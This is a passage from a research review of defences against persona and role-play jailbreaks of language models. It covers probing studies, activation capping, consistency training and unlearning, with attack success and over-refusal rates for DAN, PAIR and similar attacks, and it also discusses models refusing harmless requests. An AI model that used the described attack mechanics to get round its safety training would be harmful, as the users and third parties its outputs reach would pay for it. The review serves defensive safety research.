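ASCoT substantially improved the robustness of two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Zephyr 7B, to unseen attacks, including jailbreaks that take several turns of conversation, and over-refusal stayed low. Dabas and colleagues report that it balanced robustness and over-refusal well compared with other defences. Compared with two commercial reasoning models from 2025, their open model was competitive with Claude Sonnet 4 and did better than OpenAI's o4-mini on most attack families, at similar over-refusal rates.

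A model trained to refuse combinations of techniques could answer plain harmless questions and still refuse harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, as Jiang and colleagues' model did when its training left such prompts out. The over-refusal result rules this out only if the harmless prompts used to measure it were built from the same techniques.

Dabas and colleagues also varied the training data. Covering more techniques improved protection against new attacks more than adding data did. Training on prompts with one technique each was enough to resist simple attacks, but the model needed training on prompts that combined more techniques to resist complicated ones.

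This agrees with Kim and colleagues' experiment, where training on three sentence endings helped little with the others. A developer who can add 1,000 training prompts would probably do better to use them to cover a technique that DAN doesn't use than to write more versions of DAN.

### Do different attacks have the same cause?

Two prompts can fit the same description and still work for different reasons. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) looked for a shared cause inside five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They applied 35 attack methods to the same 300 harmful requests and recorded the model's activations at the last token of each prompt, before it responded. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict from these activations whether the jailbreak would succeed. Half the examples were successes, so random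 guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The probes were right more than 80% of the time on new prompts from the same 35 methods for three of the models, and at least 70% of the time for the other two. Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful attacks, trained probes on nine and tested them on the tenth, and repeated this for each attack. Peng and colleagues' six-strategy benchmark did not include this kind of test.

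Mean accuracy on the held-out attack was typically under 70% and often below the 50% expected from guessing. Only a few probes exceeded 80%. The probes transferred well throughout only on the Mistral model, which had no explicit safety fine-tuning. Where accuracy was below 50%, the features that predicted success for the other nine attacks tended to predict failure for the new one.

Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different non-linear features, which no single direction in the activations captures. They also checked that the model uses what the probes had found by changing its activations. Pushing the activations towards what a non-linear probe associated with success nearly doubled the attack success rate (ASR) on plain harmful requests. Pushing them the other way reduced harmful answers more than a simple round of safety fine-tuning did.

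But the poor transfer may have a simpler explanation. Attacks differ greatly in how often they work, so a probe could score well by identifying the attack and predicting its usual success rate. That shortcut would be useless on an attack that wasn't in the training data, whatever mechanism makes the attack work. Balancing successes and failures across the whole dataset doesn't remove the shortcut unless they are also balanced within each attack.

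Successes were also rare on some models. The best attack on Llama 3.2 3B worked 42 times in 300 (14%), which leaves few examples for testing. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that there may be universal features their probes could not detect.

If their reading is right, a model that refuses nine kinds of attack has no dependable protection against a tenth. That is evidence against a single fix for all attacks, but it doesn't directly answer the question about personas, because the ten attacks also include methods that involve no character, such as asking for a Wikipedia article on the harmful topic. Two of the strongest attacks were personas. AIM succeeded more than 90% of the time on Mistral, and a developer-mode prompt succeeded 40% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B. The most relevant comparison would be a probe trained on one of these personas and tested on the other, and an average over all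 ten attacks can hide a good result on that test.

### What role-play does to the refusal signal

More recent work suggests that persona jailbreaks share a mechanism with each other, even if they don't share one with other attacks. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates two signals in Llama 3.1 8B. One is a direction in the activations that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, measured at the end of the request. The other is linked to refusing and is measured at the tokens between the request and the answer. The paper then examines successful jailbreaks that used DAN, the automated attack PAIR, or CodeAttack, which hides the request in code.

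| Prompt | Harm signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Active | Active |
| DAN | Active | Suppressed |
| PAIR | Suppressed | Active |
| CodeAttack | Suppressed | Suppressed |

With DAN, then, the model still detects that the request is harmful but doesn't refuse. The PAIR result is harder to explain, since the model complied even though its refusal signal was active. With both jailbreaks, the harm signal was strong once the model had begun writing, but by then it was already committed to answering.

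Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, found the same pattern with more careful controls. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, and put both into four role-play prompts they had written. For each model, they took the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests, without role-play (r) and with it (δ), and measured how much of the original difference remained:

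strength = ⟨δ, r⟩ / ‖r‖²

The value is near 1 if role-play left the distinction as strong as before and near 0 if the distinction almost disappeared. In successful jailbreaks, the distinction stayed strong at the request but weakened at the tokens where the answer begins. This held across three model families and two sets of harmful requests, and program-generated role-play prompts produced a similar pattern. Reversing some of the internal changes that role-play caused made the models refuse again, so those changes helped cause the compliance.

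This is fairly encouraging for protection against new personas. If personas in general weaken the link between recognizing harm and refusing, training that strengthens the link could work on personas the model wasn't trained on. Chua and colleagues tried something close to this by fine-tuning models so that the harm signal and the refusal signal become active together on harmful input. The average attack success rate over four attacks fell by a factor of 4.67 on Llama 3.1 8B and 4.75 on Qwen 2.5 7B, without an increase in over-refusal. Ordinary refusal training on collected jailbreaks doesn't target this link.

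Chowdhury and colleagues also divided their role-play prompts into three parts (the persona, the scenario around the request, and the closing instructions) and tested all eight combinations. Each part's effect depended on which others were present, and a part with little effect alone could become influential when combined with another.

That weakens the dictionary as an explanation, because a sparse reconstruction describes an attack as a weighted sum of techniques, and the model's response isn't additive. A persona could have a small weight and still be the part that makes the jailbreak work. This also helps explain why Dabas and colleagues needed to train on combinations, since a model trained on each technique separately may never have encountered the interaction that defeats it.

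### What one axis for 275 roles implies

The strongest evidence for a mechanism common to all personas is the line that runs from theatrical characters to the default assistant. Lu and colleagues found nearly the same line in all three open models they studied, each from a different company. The roles' positions on it correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models.

If every character lies somewhere on this line, a new persona has nowhere unfamiliar to go. A defence could then ignore the wording and simply stop the model from moving too far from the assistant. Lu and colleagues did this with a method called activation capping. At chosen layers, it replaces the activation h with

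h − v · min( ⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0 )

where v is the direction of the assistant and τ is a minimum. If the activation is already far enough in the assistant's direction, the second term is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise the formula moves it back to the minimum.

Persona jailbreaks succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time on the three models, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without a persona. Capping, tested on two of the models, reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% with no loss on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. At those starting rates, a 60% cut would leave roughly 26% to 35% of the jailbreaks working.

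Distance from the assistant only partly explains how often a model gives harmful answers. Lu and colleagues had a model play each role, then asked it harmful questions in the next turn. The model gave harmful answers more often in roles further from the assistant, but the correlation was only 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation. The demon gave more harmful answers than the angel, though both were about equally far from the assistant. Moving away from the assistant seems to make harmful answers possible, and the character then affects whether the model gives them.

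*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) adds some evidence that character plays a role. Successful persona jailbreaks strongly activated a direction for an "evil" persona, while failed direct harmful requests did not. The models had been fine-tuned or backdoored to have the evil character, so the result may not hold for ordinary models.

Lu and colleagues also did not test whether refusal training generalises. Their method, capping, changes the model while it runs and requires access to its activations. Training a model to refuse 100 personas might make it better at staying in the assistant character, which should help against new personas, or might only teach it to refuse those 100. A developer could check by measuring whether unseen personas move the trained model less along the axis than they moved the original. Even a good result would need to be repeated on other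 models, because none of the three that Lu and colleagues studied was a frontier or reasoning model.

### Whether any defender can cover the combinations

Even if attackers never invent another technique, they can combine the known ones in so many ways that any training set includes only a tiny fraction of the combinations. The 397 entries in the dictionary allow 78,606 pairs and about 80 billion sets of five. According to Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer*, the 13,311 tactics and roughly 50,500 harmful requests behind WildJailbreak can form more than 8 trillion prompts with two tactics each.

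Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, work out what this means for a defender with limited resources. An attacker has a harmful aim i and hides it with a combination s of k techniques. The defender divides a budget c among the pairs of aim and combination, with effort r(i, s) on each. The chance of catching an attack is

a(i, s) = min{ 1, Σₜ T(t→s) · r(i, t) }

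where T(t→s) is the share of the effort spent on combination t that also protects against combination s. The attacker always picks the combination that the defender is least likely to catch. If nothing transfers between combinations, the share of attacks that succeed when both sides play as well as they can is

J = 1 − ( c / C(n, k) ) · maxᵢ p(i)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k techniques from n, and p(i) is how common harmful aim i is. Since C(n, k) grows very quickly, J approaches 1, and a larger budget hardly helps. The version of the paper at the machine learning conference ICML, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Attacks on Large Language Models via Compositional Skills*, describes this as an inherent advantage for the attacker.

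The result depends heavily on the assumption that defensive effort doesn't transfer between combinations, which Wu and colleagues present as a conservative case. Suppose an attacker has one harmful aim and uses two techniques per prompt, and the defender has a budget of 10, enough to cover ten single techniques perfectly. Suppose also that effort on one pair carries over, at some fixed strength, to every pair that shares a technique with it. If the defender spreads the budget evenly, the attacker succeeds at these rates.

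| Techniques available | Pairs | No transfer | 10% transfer | 20% transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 78% | 42% | 7% |
| 20 | 190 | 95% | 76% | 57% |

With ten techniques, a modest amount of transfer removes most of the attacker's advantage, but with twenty the same transfer helps much less, because the budget is spread over four times as many pairs. So the formula doesn't show that training on combinations must fail. The result depends heavily on the amount of transfer, T, which experiments on held-out attacks estimate. Jiang and colleagues' training on mixed tactics also protected against DAN prompts, so the transfer there is clearly above zero. Kirch and colleagues' probes suggest that it could be small between unrelated kinds of attack.

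Wu and colleagues also analyse a version of the game with limited transfer, where they assume that an answer becomes less useful as the attacker combines more techniques, since a reply hidden in a poem inside a story takes work to decode. The attacker then has a best number of techniques to use, and a defender can concentrate on moderately complex prompts. Wu and colleagues don't estimate T for any real model. In *Player One* (Smith, 2026), a University of Illinois news article, lead author Xinbo Wu says that he next wants to study, among other things, how the defence generalises across related skills.

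As a defence, they recommend misleading the attacker. The system appears to accept some harmful requests but returns useless answers, so the attacker wastes effort on a weakness that isn't there. In the theory, this removes the advantage attackers get from the number of combinations. This assumes that attackers can't tell a useless answer from a real one. Also, a harmless user whom the system misjudges would get bad information instead of a refusal.

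Their experiments roughly measure how much combining techniques helps. They attacked the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 with an added filter on prompts and answers, and counted an attempt as successful if it passed the filter and the answer helped with the hidden aim. Ready-made templates from the website Jailbreak Chat succeeded 0% of the time. An attacker using one technique per prompt succeeded 20% of the time with two techniques to choose from, 31% with five and 45% with ten. Using two techniques per prompt raised the 45% only to 50%.

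In this test, adding techniques helped the attacker far more than combining them, even though ten techniques can form 45 pairs. This fits Dabas and colleagues' finding that coverage matters most. But GPT-3.5 had no special training against these ten techniques, so single techniques already worked well, which left less for combinations to add. Combinations might matter much more against a model that refuses each technique by itself.

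## Training a model to answer the same with and without a persona

A developer who can't cover every combination of techniques can instead try to make the persona irrelevant. Chat models already refuse most harmful requests made without one. If a model treated a persona prompt like the bare request inside it, it would refuse those requests under any persona, including new ones. Researchers call training towards this goal consistency training.

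Li and colleagues built a version of this training for personas, called Persona-Invariant Alignment, and tested it on personas that were not in the training data. The earlier experiments held out requests, attack strategies or sentence endings, so this one comes closest to testing whether refusal carries over to a new persona.

### How much the persona matters

In an ideal model, a persona should not change the chance of a safe answer. Li and colleagues call this condition the structural separation hypothesis. Existing models are far from meeting it. On StrongREJECT, a public set of 313 harmful requests, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests on their own and to 77.3% when a held-out persona was added.

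To turn the condition into something a developer can train on, they use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. Here it measures how much the choice of persona P tells you about the model's response Y to a harmful request q:

I(Y; P | q) = average over p of KL( π(·|p,q) ‖ m(·|q) )

The distribution m(·|q) is the average of the model's responses over all personas. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

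KL(a ‖ b) = Σ_y a(y) · log( a(y) / b(y) )

It is zero when the two are identical. If every persona led to the same distribution of responses, the mutual information would be zero too.

Nobody can compute m, because it averages over every persona that anyone could write. Li and colleagues replace it with a reference distribution ρ(·|q) that doesn't depend on the persona. Splitting log(π/ρ) into log(π/m) + log(m/ρ) and averaging over personas gives

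average over p of KL( π(·|p,q) ‖ ρ(·|q) ) = I(Y; P | q) + KL( m(·|q) ‖ ρ(·|q) )

The last term can't be negative, so the left side is at least as large as the mutual information. Training that lowers the left side therefore lowers an upper bound on the persona's influence. They use the model's own response to the bare request as ρ.

The bound is correct, but it limits an average, and an attacker needs only one persona that works. Suppose a model always refuses under 99 of 100 personas and always complies under the last one. The mutual information is then about 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit if the model always complied under half of the personas. An attacker who finds the one persona still succeeds every time.

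Mutual information also reflects style, so a model that refuses like a pirate for one persona and like a butler for another would have a high value even though it is safe. The value would be zero for a model that gave the same weapon instructions under every persona.

### The loss

The consistency term in the training loss is

L_consistency = average over p and q of KL( π̄(·|q) ‖ π(·|p,q) )

The bar means that training holds the persona-free distribution fixed and adjusts only the distribution with the persona. Otherwise, training could move each distribution toward the other, and the model would get worse at refusing requests without a persona.

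The loss reverses the order of the two distributions in the bound. Li and colleagues chose this because they expected the order in the bound to push the model towards a single stock refusal. But the reversed version is no longer an upper bound on the mutual information, and it penalises rare harmful answers less. For example, suppose a model refuses 99.9% of the time without a persona and 90% of the time with one. Counting only whether it refuses, and using natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.10 and the quantity in the bound is about 0.37. If the model never complied without a persona, the quantity in the bound would be infinite, while the loss would be only about 0.11.

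Consistency alone also can't tell the model which answers are good, since it copies whatever the model does without a persona. The full loss therefore has two more terms:

L = L_preference + 0.1 · L_supervised + L_consistency

The preference term is the direct preference optimisation loss. The supervised term trains the model on helpful answers to harmless requests, to limit over-refusal.

### The training data and the held-out personas

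The training set had 35,000 examples, including 10,000 preference pairs for harmful requests wrapped in one of 100 personas and 10,000 for harmful requests without a persona. The other 15,000 were harmless requests with helpful answers. Qwen3-Max, a larger Alibaba model, rewrote a third of these answers to suit a random persona, so that the model being trained wouldn't learn to treat every persona as a sign of harm. These examples serve a similar purpose to the harmless look-alikes in WildJailbreak.

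An automated search produced the training personas by repeatedly rewriting character descriptions and keeping those that made a model answer harmful questions. Li and colleagues then chose 100 that were short, varied and successful at least 60% of the time.

They tested the models on personas of a different style. They developed these from personality types like those in the Myers–Briggs questionnaire, using a different search method on Qwen3-Max, while the models in training were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The ASR figures below are averages over seven sets of harmful prompts, and the over-refusal figures are averages over five sets of harmless ones.

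| Training | ASR, Qwen | ASR, Llama | Over-refusal, Qwen | Over-refusal, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1% | 30.2% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| Preference training only | 44.7% | 15.2% | 6.7% | 16.2% |
| Supervised training only | 12.2% | 7.5% | 19.7% | 15.8% |
| Full method without the consistency term | 9.9% | 7.2% | 11.4% | 18.5% |
| Full method | 5.4% | 5.2% | 9.1% | 17.9% |

### What the consistency term adds

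The full method lowered the attack success rate by 54.7 points on Qwen and 25.0 points on Llama. Without the consistency term, training lowered it by 50.2 and 23.0 points, so the other parts of the training accounted for about 92% of the improvement on both models.

The term looks more useful when its effect is measured as a share of the attacks that succeeded without it. It stopped 45% of them on Qwen and 28% on Llama. Over 1,000 attempts, that would mean 54 harmful answers instead of 99 on Qwen, and 52 instead of 72 on Llama.

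Two thirds of the gain on Llama came from one test set of DAN-style prompts. Across the other six sets, the term lowered the average ASR by less than one point, and on two of them the ASR rose slightly. Li and colleagues describe the term as critical for defending against new personas, which is a fair reading of the Qwen results but not of the Llama ones. The clearest gain on Qwen was on 200 harmful requests from XSTest, where harmful answers fell from 25 (12.5%) to 3 (1.5%).

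The term also lowered over-refusal slightly on both models. Defences usually reduce one kind of error but increase the other, as happened with Gupta and colleagues' models. Because this term reduced both, it probably helped the models tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

The row without the consistency term may be the most important result in the table. The training in that row combines preference training on known personas and plain requests with some helpful examples, which is close to what a developer would do anyway. It reduced the success rate of new personas from 60.1% to 9.9% on Qwen and from 30.2% to 7.2% on Llama. Refusal training on 100 personas evidently carried over to personas the model had not seen.

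The full method is harder to compare with preference or supervised training alone, because the appendix doesn't list the training data for those two baselines. If the preference-only model trained on the same persona pairs, adding helpful examples must have reduced ASR on Qwen from 44.7% to 9.9%. That is possible, since harmless look-alikes improved refusal in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, but a simpler explanation is that the baseline never trained on personas.

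The supervised baseline must have been trained on some refusals, because training only on helpful answers would be unlikely to make Qwen refuse 43% of the harmless requests in one test set. It is unclear whether the refusals in the training data were responses to persona prompts. The comparison between training with and without the consistency term is safer to rely on, because the rest of the training appears to be the same.

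### Role-play and the DAN prompts

A model could resist new personas by refusing to play any character. Li and colleagues checked for this with CharacterEval, a Chinese benchmark of role-playing ability, and found that scores barely changed.

| CharacterEval score | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in character | 2.833 | 2.823 | 2.692 | 2.632 |
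| Conversation | 3.645 | 3.631 | 3.463 | 3.434 |
| Appeal of the role-play | 3.054 | 3.054 | 2.860 | 2.815 |

In one printed example, the trained Qwen model refused a request for bomb instructions while keeping some of the character's voice. The method aims to separate style from safety in this way.

The results on WildJailbreak's harmless look-alikes are less reassuring for Llama, whose refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 21.9% (27 to 46 of 210 prompts). Qwen's rose only from 1.0% to 2.8%. Neither test puts a harmless question behind one of the evolved personas, which would have been the clearest check.

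With a held-out persona added to the prompts, the full method had its highest ASR on the DAN set, at 17.6% on Qwen and 13.3% on Llama. This set contains the 1,405 jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues collected. The table compares these results with those on two other sets that have figures both with and without a persona.

| Test set | Qwen trained, no persona | Qwen trained, held-out persona | Llama trained, no persona | Llama trained, held-out persona |
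|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 6.5% | 5.3% | 7.5% | 6.5% |
| WildGuardTest | 1.2% | 4.9% | 1.1% | 3.8% |
| DAN | 14.0% | 17.6% | 3.2% | 13.3% |

If the method had fully worked, the two columns for each model would match, as they do on HarmBench. On WildGuardTest, a set that mixes plain and jailbreak-styled prompts, a persona still made harmful answers three to four times as common, and on Llama it had a similar effect on the DAN prompts. All the rates are far lower than before training, when a held-out persona raised Qwen's ASR on HarmBench from 12.5% to 63.3%.

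The DAN prompts without an added persona are a useful test because people wrote them, which puts them at step 4 of the novelty scale, a persona from a different source. On these prompts, the full method cut the ASR from 32.9% to 14.0% on Qwen and from 13.3% to 3.2% on Llama. Without the consistency term, the ASR was 15.2% on Qwen and 6.2% on Llama. Training on short, machine-written characters therefore gave some protection against human-written scripts, but on Qwen it removed only a little over half of the successful attacks, and the consistency term made almost no difference.

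Some of the remaining failures may not be serious, because this collection includes the role-play stories that Piet and colleagues set aside, and answers to those are probably explicit fiction rather than dangerous instructions.

### How hard the test was

The held-out personas were new but fairly similar to the training personas. Qwen3-Max helped make both groups, and automated searches developed both by rewriting short descriptions. In Li and colleagues' search, the rewriting model had to keep each description between 20 and 100 words. Li and colleagues then placed every persona in the same template, with the character on one line and the question on the next. A model could use that layout as a cue to apply more scrutiny to the question. DAN prompts, which run to several hundred words, don't share the layout. The held-out personas therefore belong at step 3 of the novelty scale, or between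 steps 3 and 4.

The held-out personas were also weaker attacks than the ones the search had found for these models. Averaged over the same seven sets, the search's best personas had an ASR of 74.7% on the untrained Qwen and 61.0% on the untrained Llama, compared with 60.1% and 30.2% for the held-out ones. On Llama, the held-out personas were therefore about half as effective as the search's best even before training.

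The tests also used a fixed set of personas. Li and colleagues describe their method as a contest in which the attacker keeps searching against the latest version of the model, but they report no search against the finished models. Such a search took about five hours on four graphics cards, so a determined attacker could run one. Both models are small and date from 2024, so the results may not hold for larger models.

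### Consistency training on other jailbreaks

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* applies the same idea to a wider range of jailbreaks, using models that include Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model from Google. For each model, the researchers found between 830 and 1,330 harmful requests that it refused when asked directly but answered when the request was wrapped in a jailbreak, such as a role-play.

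The study compared two ways of making the model consistent. Output matching trains the model to answer the wrapped request with its own refusal of the bare request. Activation matching penalises the squared distance between the model's internal activations on the wrapped prompt and those on the bare prompt, over the closing tokens that the two prompts share. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

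| Training | ASR, ClearHarm | ASR, WildGuardTest | Refusal, XSTest | Refusal, look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 10.5% | 1.9% |
| Output matching | 2.9% | 8.4% | 22.1% | 26.9% |
| Activation matching | 52.2% | 24.0% | 18.6% | 4.8% |
| Preference training | 3.5% | 8.1% | 16.3% | 36.2% |
| Supervised, refusals from an older model | 11.2% | 13.9% | 17.4% | 12.5% |

Output matching stopped most of the jailbreaks, but the refusal rate on harmless look-alikes rose from 1.9% to 26.9%. Every jailbreak-styled prompt in the training data ended in a refusal, as in Jiang and colleagues' runs without look-alikes. With such data, consistency training is ordinary adversarial training in which the model writes its own refusals. The researchers left out harmless examples to compare the methods in isolation, and they expect adding some would fix the over-refusal.

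Unlike output matching, activation matching caused few extra refusals of look-alikes but left many jailbreaks working. The researchers also noticed that after activation matching, Gemini more often stayed in character while giving no useful help, whereas after output matching it tended to drop the character and refuse.

These results don't show whether the protection extends to new personas, because the test mixed jailbreaks from the training data with others that weren't in it, and the paper doesn't report separate figures for the two groups.

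### Training on the model's own attempts

Output matching trains a model on refusals written in advance. The model never practises on the answers it would actually give to a wrapped prompt. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, the model being trained writes its own response y to the wrapped prompt x̃, and a frozen copy of the original model scores each token as if it were a response to the bare request x:

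δₜ = log π(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x̃) − log π₀(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

The value is large when the model writes something the frozen copy would be unlikely to write without the wrapper, such as the opening of a harmful answer. Its average over the model's own responses is the KL divergence with the persona distribution first. Li and colleagues use this order in their bound and the reverse order in their loss.

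The original models had an attack success rate of 32% to 38% on new requests wrapped in the same role-plays and scenarios as the training data. On-policy training and output matching each brought that rate close to zero.

In a second, much harder test, the researchers trained a separate attacker model against each finished defence. The attacker had 40 attempts at each of 83 requests that were not in its training set, and it could use the earlier replies and scores to revise its prompts.

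| Model | ASR, no defence | ASR, output matching | ASR, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These figures come from the appendix. The abstract and main text give other values for output matching, and one sentence in the introduction puts the attacker's success rate against it at 87%. In every version, on-policy training held the ASR at about 1% or less. Unlike Li and colleagues' test, this one used an adaptive attacker, which could write new characters and scenarios. With 83 requests, the true rate could be as high as about 4% even if the observed rate was zero. The attacker was also a small model that started from examples of the same kind of role-play, so a person with a different idea might do better.

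A model that refused all role-play would also score zero, and the paper reports no refusal rates on harmless role-play for these models. On-policy training also lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 57.1% to 37.9% on graduate-level science questions and from 80.8% to 59.2% on mathematics, which is some cause for concern. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b lost only 5.0 and 2.2 points on the same tests. Output matching reduced gpt-oss-20b's accuracy to 3.5% and 6.8%, so its perfect defence in the table means little, because a broken model can't give useful harmful answers either.

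Instruction-following also got worse on all three models, by 8 to 16 points after on-policy training. The models may have learned to ignore parts of the prompt, a risk that *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* raises for its own methods, but general damage from the training could also explain the drop.

An informal 2026 experiment trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B so that its activations on a request from a user claiming to be a novelist matched those on the bare request, then tested it on a similar prompt from a user claiming to be a screenwriter. The model refused both prompts more often without refusing more harmless questions, while supervised training on the same data made it refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The two wrappers use nearly the same story, so this is step 2 or 3 at most.

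### When a persona should matter

All these methods assume that the persona is irrelevant to whether an answer is safe. In *Making Your LLMs More Objective*, Cao (2026) argues that when a developer assigns traits in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation, the content of the request alone should determine whether the model refuses. In tests on three small open models, hostile characters, benign roles and ordinary personality traits all changed the models' decisions. Some of these personas made a model answer harmful requests, and others made it refuse harmless ones.

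To measure this, Cao counts how often a trait changes the decision on the same request:

flip rate = share of (request, trait) pairs where the decision differs from the decision without a trait

On Llama 3.2 3B, the flip rate was 12.4% for harmful requests and 11.4% for harmless ones. Cao then used consistency training to make the model reproduce its trait-free responses to both kinds of request, so that refusing everything would no longer fit the data. The flip rates fell to 7.8% and 5.2%, but refusal of harmful requests also fell, from 71.4% to 68.9%, and refusal of harmless ones rose from 14.0% to 16.9%.

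Training the model to give the next token the same probabilities with and without a persona worked better, and the model refused 74.9% of harmful requests. Cao's preferred method corrects the model's activations only along the few directions in which traits shift them. Four directions accounted for 77% to 79% of the variation between traits, which fits Lu and colleagues' finding that characters differ mostly along one main direction. If new personas shift the activations along the same few directions, the correction should work on them too.

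Personas can also make a model safer. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), giving a model the role of a safety monitor raised its refusal of jailbreak attempts from 53.2% to 70.9%. A model that ignored its persona would lose that benefit. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models with an assigned persona were at first more likely both to answer harmful requests and to refuse harmless ones. As the conversation went on, they moved back towards their usual behaviour on harmful requests.

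The risk of some requests also depends on the setting. A question about the maximum dose of a sedative is routine in a tool for hospital pharmacists but worrying in a homework helper for children. A company running either service will describe it to the model partly through a persona, and would want the model to take that persona into account. Li and colleagues avoid most of this difficulty by applying their condition only to requests that are harmful whoever is asking. Cao's version also covers harmless requests, so if the training traits included a cautious tutor for children, the model would learn to answer as freely in that role as it does by default.

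The difficulty with using the setting is that a model usually can't check it. Anyone can write that they run a hospital. For requests where a single answer could do serious harm, a one-sided condition seems more sensible than equality:

π(safe response | p, q) ≥ π(safe response | q)

A persona could then make the model more careful but never less. For milder requests, a developer might accept a persona that makes the model somewhat less careful if it comes from the system prompt rather than from the user. Existing measures don't fit this condition well, since the flip rate treats a persona that makes the model refuse a bomb request the same as one that makes it answer.

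## Safety training that contains no persona prompts

Li and colleagues' training on 100 personas protected models against personas they had not seen, but the persona prompts may not be the reason. The training also included 10,000 harmful requests with no persona, and none of the reported runs clearly leaves out only the persona prompts. If a model trained only on the plain requests resists new personas just as well, the protection does not come from the persona prompts.

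Jiang and colleagues' model trained only on plain requests still answered 43.7% of DAN prompts, against 14.0% for the model trained on all four kinds of data, which suggests that persona prompts in the training data matter. But the plain-only model had ordinary refusal training, and other methods get more protection from plain requests.

### Unlearning harmful answers

A persona prompt changes a harmful question a great deal, but the harmful answer, such as instructions for a bomb, stays much the same. In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) therefore trained models to stop producing harmful answers, a method called unlearning, instead of only teaching them to recognise harmful questions.

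They took 200 plain harmful questions from HarmBench, trained on 100 and kept the other 100 for testing. Each training question came with a refusal and with a harmful answer, which they got from a model without safeguards. They added 1,000 ordinary conversations and no jailbreak prompts. In the notation used earlier, with y⁺ for the refusal, y⁻ for the harmful answer and π₀ for the original model, their own version of unlearning minimises

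L = − α · log σ( −β · log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ) − γ · log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y|x, ordinary conversation)

The first term falls as the harmful answer becomes less probable than it was in the original model. The second trains the model to refuse, and the third preserves its normal behaviour. Supervised refusal training uses only the last two.

They also tested preference training and circuit breakers, which push the model's activations on a harmful answer away from their original direction. The table shows results on the 100 questions that were not in the training data. The hand-written column averages over ten jailbreaks: four assign the model one or more characters, two switch on a supposed developer mode, and four use other tricks. The over-refusal column uses XSTest.

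| Model | Training | ASR, plain | ASR, hand-written | ASR, PAIR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Ordinary conversations only | 67.0% | 74.2% | 73.0% | 2.8% |
| Mistral 7B | Refusal training | 34.0% | 27.3% | 65.0% | 5.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Preference training, small β | 0% | 0.4% | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Circuit breakers | 0% | 7.4% | 19.0% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Unlearning | 1.0% | 1.7% | 26.0% | 7.2% |
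| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary conversations only | 25.0% | 67.8% | 80.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal training | 17.0% | 54.3% | 69.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Preference training, small β | 0% | 0.2% | 14.0% | 35.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Circuit breakers | 0% | 3.9% | 7.0% | 5.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unlearning | 0% | 0.8% | 15.0% | 29.6% |

Zhang and colleagues don't report the persona prompts separately, but the average attack success rate (ASR) limits how high the rate on those prompts could be. Ten prompts with 100 questions each make 1,000 attempts, so the 0.8% average on Llama is eight successes. Even if all eight came from the six prompts with a character or developer mode, the ASR on those would be 8/600, or 1.3%. The same calculation gives 2.8% on Mistral. Li and colleagues' full method left an ASR of 5.2% on Llama 3.1 8B with 100 personas in training, but their test personas, questions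 and judge were different, so the figures don't show which method works better.

Refusal training used the same 100 questions and refusals but barely helped Llama, whose ASR on hand-written jailbreaks was still 54.3%. Whether training without persona prompts achieves a low ASR therefore depends on how it uses the harmful answers.

### Why forgetting one crime affects another

A model that has unlearned an answer won't give it when prompted with a new persona. Less obviously, unlearning how to steal can also reduce the chance that it gives instructions for a bomb. Zhang and colleagues call this a ripple effect and attribute it to the similarity of harmful answers.

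In the original models' activations, plain harmful questions formed one cluster, but the same questions inside jailbreaks fell into new clusters. This would explain why a model that learned to refuse the plain questions doesn't refuse the jailbreak versions. Harmful answers to many different questions stayed close together, away from harmless answers, so training that makes some harmful answers less probable can also affect nearby ones.

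Harmful answers also share steps. The training data included an answer about buying a gun illegally with a fake ID, and a test answer about getting a bomb through airport security also used a fake ID. After unlearning, the probability that the model would write that step fell from 0.153 to about 0.0000002. Stock openings that introduce a list of steps became just as unlikely after harmful questions, but after a harmless question about business etiquette in Japan, the probability of a similar opening fell only from 0.934 to 0.928.

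To measure the effect on whole answers, they used perplexity,

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

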